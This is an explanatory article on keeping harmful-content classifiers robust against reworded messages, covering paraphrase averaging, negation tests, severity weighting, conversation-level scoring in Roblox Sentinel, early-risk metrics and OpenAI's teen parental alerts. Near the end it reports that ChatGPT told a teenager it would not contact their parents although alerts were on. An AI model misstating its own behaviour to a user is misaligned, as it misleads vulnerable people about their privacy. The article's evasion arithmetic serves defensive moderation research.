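Averaging over paraphrases more than halved BERT's worst result, while adversarial training helped much less. Against rewritten sentences, which most resemble ordinary paraphrasing, having a language model clean up the message once worked better than averaging, as long as both systems used a single classifier.

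The full detector adds a small network that decides how much each score should count. It starts from the principle that a score is less reliable when the classifiers disagree about that version of the message or when one classifier's scores vary widely between versions. The weights reflect trust in a score, not the cost of an error. Chai and colleagues then use adversarial training on the classifiers and the weighting network in turn, with separate data for each so that the network learns its weights from examples the classifiers weren't trained on.

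The full detector misclassified 13.2% of posts altered by a kind of attack not included in its training, compared with 14.2% for the best alternative. Using five classifiers helped most, since the error rate was 30.7% with BERT alone. The rate rose to 16.8% without adversarial training and to 14.8% with fixed weights instead of learned ones. The altered posts appear to have been a fixed set, so someone who could test messages against the finished system might evade it more often.

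The approach takes a lot of compute, because five classifiers each score the original message and its nine paraphrases, for a total of 50 scores per message. It would also be difficult to use for detecting child exploitation. Chai and colleagues chose an open LLaMA model because many advanced language models restrict their responses to harmful text. If a model softened an abusive message while paraphrasing it, the average score would fall and the message could be missed, but a faithful paraphrase would be new abusive text.

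### When one word reverses the meaning

All the methods that reward consistency risk teaching the classifier to ignore small differences that matter, such as an added "not" or the quotation marks that turn a threat into a victim's report of one. A classifier that ignores these details will flag prevention messages and survivors' accounts. It can also miss harm, because people can express despair by negating a hopeful statement.

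*HateCheck* (2020) introduced a set of tests for this problem in hate speech detection. It grew out of a review of earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, and it compares hateful sentences with harmless ones that are easy to confuse with them. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 29 kinds of test, including:

- 140 hateful sentences that negate a positive statement, such as one denying that a group's lives matter
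- 133 harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as one saying that nobody in a group deserves to die
- 173 harmless sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it

The language models and two commercial systems in the original tests all had serious weaknesses. They did poorly on negated hate, replies that condemned hate and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, which suggests that they were too sensitive to particular words. The same sensitivity can cause classifiers to miss paraphrases.

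Those results are old, and newer guard models may handle negation much better. Consistency training could undo some of that progress if the paraphrases are unreliable. In the earlier example about letting nobody in and preventing unauthorised access, training changed Llama Guard's safety scores for the two sentences to 0.12 and 0.44, so the model flagged both. This made its verdicts consistent, but the milder second sentence is arguably harmless. Pinneri and Louizos instructed the model that checked their paraphrases to look for negation, but their main tests, which measure consistency and overall accuracy, don't show whether the guard models still detect a reversal of meaning.

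A model can also give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a request. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested chatbots on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, with five paraphrases of each. On average, the replies were all safe for 53% of the sets, all unsafe for 21% and mixed for 25%. These figures are for chatbots' replies, but the same problem applies to classifiers' verdicts. A measure of consistency would score the all-unsafe sets as highly as the all-safe ones, and training that removed the mixed results could make those sets either all safe or all unsafe.

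A sound evaluation therefore measures how often the verdict flips under two kinds of edit. The verdict should rarely flip when a paraphrase keeps the meaning, and it should usually flip when a small edit makes a harmful message harmless. Both measures are needed because a classifier that gives every message the same verdict scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

Later projects offer ways to write the second kind of test. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) has one language model write the sentences and another check them. For negated hate, it checks that the sentence contains a negation and becomes hateful when the negation is removed. For replies that quote hate to condemn it, it extracts the quotation and checks that it is hateful. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the AutoMod filter on the streaming platform Twitch, had GPT-4o use 20 sensitive phrases in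 empowering or educational statements. Child-safety and self-harm teams could build similar tests from survivors' accounts, prevention advice and reports of someone else's words.

### Adding severity weights

One way teams could combine severity weights with these methods is to choose a lower target for more serious content in consistency training. With weights of 19 for missing suicidal ideation and 200 for missing imminent self-harm, the formula sets the target at the 5th percentile for ideation and at roughly the lowest score in the set for imminent self-harm.

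A target that low depends on every paraphrase being accurate, because one that makes the message sound worse would set the target for all the others. The basic check that Pinneri and Louizos used had 64% precision, rising to 92% for its most confident results. If errors are independent, the chance that ten accepted paraphrases are all accurate is about 1% at 64% precision and about 43% at 92%.

Multiplying the consistency loss by a severity weight would push the model to score paraphrases of severe texts more alike, but it wouldn't necessarily make the model flag more of them. Once all the paraphrases in a set get the same score, the loss is zero whatever the weight. The operator could then recalibrate the scores and account for the costs in the threshold. The weights would also require someone to label the severity of the training texts, so the method would no longer work without human labels.

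Both texts in a counterfactual pair should get the same weight. If the harmful original has a weight of 50 and its harmless rewrite has a weight of 1, the original carries 98% of the pair's weight, so training again pushes the classifier to treat the words the two texts share as evidence of harm. Giving both texts a weight of 50 avoids this and still makes the pair count for more in training.

A platform that paraphrases messages as they arrive could average the scores of each message's versions and flag the message if the average exceeds the threshold set by the cost ratio. Flagging a message whenever any version exceeds the threshold would catch more harmful messages but cause many more false alarms. If each version of a harmless message has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a message with ten versions has a 9.6% chance of being flagged.

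Chai and colleagues came close to measuring such a combination. They gave more weight to the rarer class on two of their three data sets, to correct for imbalance, but their main experiments never vary those weights, so the effect is unknown. A direct test would be to train the same classifier with neither method, with severity weights only, with consistency training only, and with both. If all four versions were set to the same false-positive rate, comparing their recall on reworded messages at each severity level would show whether the weights add anything that a lower threshold doesn't.

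## Using whole conversations and user behaviour

Rewording can remove nearly all the evidence of harm from one message, but this is harder to do across a long conversation. Someone who is grooming a child has to ask for certain things, such as secrecy or a way to talk on another app, and the pattern of requests remains even if each one is reworded. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can use that pattern, provided the conversation is long enough and the platform can read it.

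### How evidence adds up

Suppose a conversation starts at log-odds of −7.6, the prevalence used earlier, and each of its 20 messages adds 0.5. No single message looks suspicious, but the total is 2.4, or a 92% chance of harm. If the sender rewords one message so that it adds nothing, the total falls only to 1.9. At a threshold of 0, the sender has to reword five of the 20 messages this way to avoid a flag.

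Increasing the weight on misses also has more effect here. With a weight of 19, the sender has to neutralise 11 messages instead of five. To force one more change of wording, the operator has to multiply the weight by only about 1.6, compared with 90 in the earlier single-message example.

The example makes the method look better than it is in two ways. It treats the messages as independent evidence, though 20 messages about the same horror film might all look slightly alarming for the same innocent reason. It also assumes that the sender rewords messages one at a time, but someone who changes how they write throughout could remove most of the evidence at once.

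Filters that work message by message seem to miss harm that builds gradually. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues recorded about 2 million public chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. They had a language model look for unsafe conversations in blocks of 50 lines, then read a sample themselves. Roblox's filters caught isolated explicit terms but often missed harm that emerged over a conversation. The researchers confirmed 54 of the 80 sampled conversations that the model had labelled as grooming. They also followed 94 users whose messages Roblox had already filtered, and found that these users kept adjusting their wording in response.

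Reading whole conversations doesn't help much with short exchanges. Four messages that add 0.5 each raise the total only to −5.6, or a 0.4% chance of harm. A new account has no earlier messages to add, and a groomer who quickly moves a child to another app leaves few messages to score. If the chat is end-to-end encrypted, only the participants can read it, so the platform has no text to score, though it may still know who contacted whom and when.

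### Roblox Sentinel

Sentinel is Roblox's system for finding early signs of child endangerment, including grooming. Roblox has run it since late 2024 and released it as open-source software in 2025. It works in four steps:

1. Software converts each message into an embedding and measures its similarity to two sets of examples. One set comes from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children, the other from users with a long record of harmless chat.
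2. Each message gets a score, which InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* describes as the ratio of its similarity to the harmful examples to its similarity to the harmless ones. Sentinel discards messages that resemble neither set.
3. Sentinel combines a user's recent scores by measuring their skewness, which is high when a few scores stand far above the rest.
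4. Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate the users whom Sentinel flags. Their decisions supply new examples for both sets.

Roblox uses skewness because an average would hide a few risky messages among many friendly ones. The table shows skewness calculated with the standard formula, scoring risky messages 1 and all others 0. Roblox also corrects for how much a user writes, so Sentinel's values would differ.

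| User's messages | Average score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 risky out of 100 | 0.05 | 4.1 |
| 5 risky out of 1,000 | 0.005 | 14.0 |
| 1 risky out of 100 | 0.01 | 9.8 |
| 50 risky out of 100 | 0.50 | 0 |

Adding 900 harmless messages cuts the average to a tenth but more than triples the skewness, so padding a conversation with small talk doesn't hide the risky part. Skewness can't be the only test, though. In the last two rows, one odd message produces a higher value than five, and an account that sends risky messages half the time has no skewness. Roblox says that one message would not be enough to send a user to an analyst. Sentinel 2.0 offers six ways of combining scores instead of two, according to Open Source For You. In one company test of 324 configurations, the best had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996, compared with 0.894 for the default. A configuration chosen as the best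 of 324 on one data set will usually do less well on new data. ROOST, the nonprofit that now distributes Sentinel, says the new version lets other platforms tune it on their own labelled examples.

Embeddings let Sentinel recognise some rewordings that share no words with its examples. But the second step may exclude a phrasing unlike anything in either set from the calculation, however harmful it is. Sentinel can then detect the sender only from other messages, or after analysts find the phrasing and add it.

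In 2025, Sentinel processed about 6 billion chat messages a day using only 13,000 harmful examples. Roblox says it contributed to about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of that year. PocketGamer.biz's *US Senate to investigate Roblox over child safety concerns* puts the company's total for all of 2025 at 65,381 reports, so those 1,200 are under 2% of it. They may still be unusually valuable, because Sentinel is designed to find cases before anyone complains.

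These are company figures, and Roblox has not published a miss rate. It credits Sentinel's early detection with 35% of the child-endangerment cases it detected in the first half of 2025. For the year to August 2026, PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports nearly 70%. Both are shares of detected cases, so neither measures recall. If Sentinel found 70 of 100 detected cases and another 100 went undetected, its recall would be 35%. Kaushik and Hasan's study can't provide a miss rate either, since they saw only public chat that had already passed through the filters and could not tell which users Roblox was investigating.

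### Putting a price on delay

A system that waits for more messages makes fewer mistakes but may act too late. Researchers in the eRisk shared tasks, where teams test their systems on the same social media histories, measure this trade-off for depression and self-harm. Each system reads a person's posts in order and decides when to raise an alert. Losada and Crestani introduced the measure, called the early risk detection error (ERDE), in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use* (2016). Each person adds one of these costs:

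- c_fp for a false alarm
- c_fn for a miss
- c_tp × lc(k) for a correct alert after k posts
- 0 for correctly raising no alert

The delay factor is lc(k) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)), where o is the number of posts after which an alert counts as late. The system's error is the average cost per person. A common choice is to set c_fn and c_tp to 1 and c_fp to the share of people at risk.

If 13 of 100 people are at risk, c_fp is 0.13. With o set to 50, the penalty for a correct alert is 0.007 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55. A system that finds ten of the 13 people after 45 posts each, misses three and raises five false alarms has an error of (10 × 0.007 + 3 + 5 × 0.13)/100, or 0.037.

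If those ten people wrote less directly and the system needed 55 posts to detect each of them, its recall would still be 77%, but its error would rise to 0.136. Never raising an alert would score slightly better, at 0.13. Rewording that only delays detection doesn't lower recall, but it could give a groomer the time he needs.

The formula increases the penalty for lateness too abruptly for most moderation work. By Elkan's reasoning, an early alert is justified at a probability of about 12%. After 55 posts, the same costs would justify an alert only above 95%, because the formula gives almost no credit for a correct alert that late. A late warning about suicide can still save a life, so a self-harm team would want a penalty that rises more gradually. It would also want to choose its own cost for a false alarm. With the costs used here, alerting on all 100 people at their first post scores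 0.113, which is better than alerting on nobody.

### Behaviour that rewording leaves unchanged

Classifiers can also use evidence that isn't in the text, such as an account's age or how many strangers it contacts. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) reports that non-verbal interactions between users help distinguish grooming chats from other chats. Roblox told Ofcom, the UK regulator, that it looks for gameplay patterns that suggest a user is older than the age on their account.

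An experiment on a different task, detecting automated Twitter accounts, gives some idea of how well evidence from user behaviour withstands rewording. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained one classifier on features of an account's text and another on its history, including its age and follower counts. He then rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human ones in features such as links, hashtags and capital letters. The text classifier's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history classifier's stayed at 0.981. A classifier using both kinds of feature stayed at 0.984.

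The behavioural result was certain in advance, because that classifier does not use the text of the tweets. The more informative finding is that account history separated bots from people so well to begin with, but this may not carry over to child safety. The bots' accounts were on average almost three years newer than the human ones. A groomer is a person and may have used an ordinary account for years, and someone who is thinking about suicide may not behave unusually on the platform.

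The data also date from 2017 and 2018, and the rewriting followed simple rules that did not change vocabulary or phrasing. The behavioural classifier did worst on the least active accounts, though its area under the curve was still 0.957. Katyal acknowledges that buying old accounts would defeat features based on account age. Relying on these features would also put honest newcomers under more suspicion, which matters on platforms that children are always joining.

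### Screening followed by review

When reviewers see only what a classifier flags, the system catches a harmful case only if both the classifier and the reviewers recognise it. If the classifier flags 95% of harmful cases and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the system catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The 90% must be measured on harmful cases that the classifier flagged, because reviewers may do better or worse on those than on harmful cases overall.

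Reviewing the conversations that screening flags lowers recall but greatly raises precision. Suppose 500 of a million conversations are harmful and screening wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. Reviewers receive 30,460 conversations, of which 1.6% are harmful. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones, about 42% of the confirmed cases are harmful.

Rewording can lower recall at both stages, because wording that gets past a classifier may also look innocent to a reviewer. The table shows the effect of a hypothetical drop in recall at each stage.

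| | Screening | Review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewording | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Rewording affects screening only | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Rewording affects both | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The share of harmful cases missed triples from 14.5% to 44% when rewording makes both stages less accurate. Weighting misses more heavily in screening can't fully reverse this. Even if screening flagged every conversation, the system would catch only 70% of the reworded cases, and reviewers would have to read a million conversations. The operator also has to improve the review stage, for example by showing reviewers the earlier conversation instead of one flagged message.

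### Missed disclosures in ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI already uses a two-stage system for its parental alerts. When software flags a teenager's conversation about suicide or self-harm, an OpenAI employee reviews it before the company notifies a linked parent. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes an OpenAI executive who told Engadget that the company aims to send the alert within an hour.

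*ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested these alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent account and chatted for between a few minutes and an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

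OpenAI disputes the result. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, a requirement it has since added to its help pages. In a statement to Marketplace, published in *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it said most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. According to Engadget, OpenAI also said a technical fault may have caused delays. The institute, which receives some funding from the OpenAI Foundation, replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and stood by its interpretation.

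The upper limit on the alert rate depends heavily on how many accounts were linked for long enough. With no alerts from 13 independent accounts, the 95% upper limit would be about 21%. If only six had been linked long enough, it would be 39%. The accounts also shared four scripted personas, so they were not fully independent.

The institute received four alerts in its wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It concludes that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of a disclosure. That is plausible, but those accounts had also sent hundreds of prompts and been linked for longer, so the test can't show which of these differences led to the alerts. One of the four alerts arrived three days after the first crisis-level disclosure, which a three-hour linking delay can't explain.

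Rewording doesn't explain these failures, because the personas disclosed their distress openly, even though some also disguised requests that ChatGPT had refused. Whether the cause was the classifier, the reviewers or the linking rule, a parent would not have been notified. A system that adds up weak signals therefore also needs a rule that triggers an alert immediately when a single message is serious enough.

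Behavioural signals failed in the same assessment. OpenAI predicts users' ages from signals such as conversation topics and when they are active, and moves likely minors to the teen version. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and none of the accounts was moved, even when the testers said they were 13.

### The cost to privacy

Conversation-level monitoring requires a platform to analyse everyone's messages and keep some record of them, though almost all are harmless. A longer record gives the classifier more evidence but exposes more private conversation if someone misuses or steals it. Roblox had about 111 million daily users in 2025. If a system wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them each day, analysts would review the chats of about 11,000 innocent people, many of them children.

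End-to-end encryption hides those conversations from the platform as well as from outsiders. Roblox can monitor its chats because they don't use it, according to Dataconomy. Platforms could instead run a classifier on each user's device and send out only an alert, but evaders could then study the classifier in private. Roblox may switch chat off where it can't moderate a language well enough. A company manager gave this reason for disabling chat in the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (2026). Disabling chat protects children from strangers there but also stops them from chatting with friends.

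Alerts to parents are also risky because a parent may be the source of the danger. One of the institute's personas was a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and a successful alert might have made things worse for them. The institute also found that ChatGPT told a teenager it wouldn't contact their parents, although alerts were switched on for the account. A teenager who believed this would have disclosed more than they meant their parents to know.

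Monitoring may also make people more evasive. People who already hide suicidal thoughts for fear of being hospitalised may write even less openly, or stop writing, if they learn that software analyses their whole history and may alert someone. The classifier would then have less evidence about the people it is meant to help.
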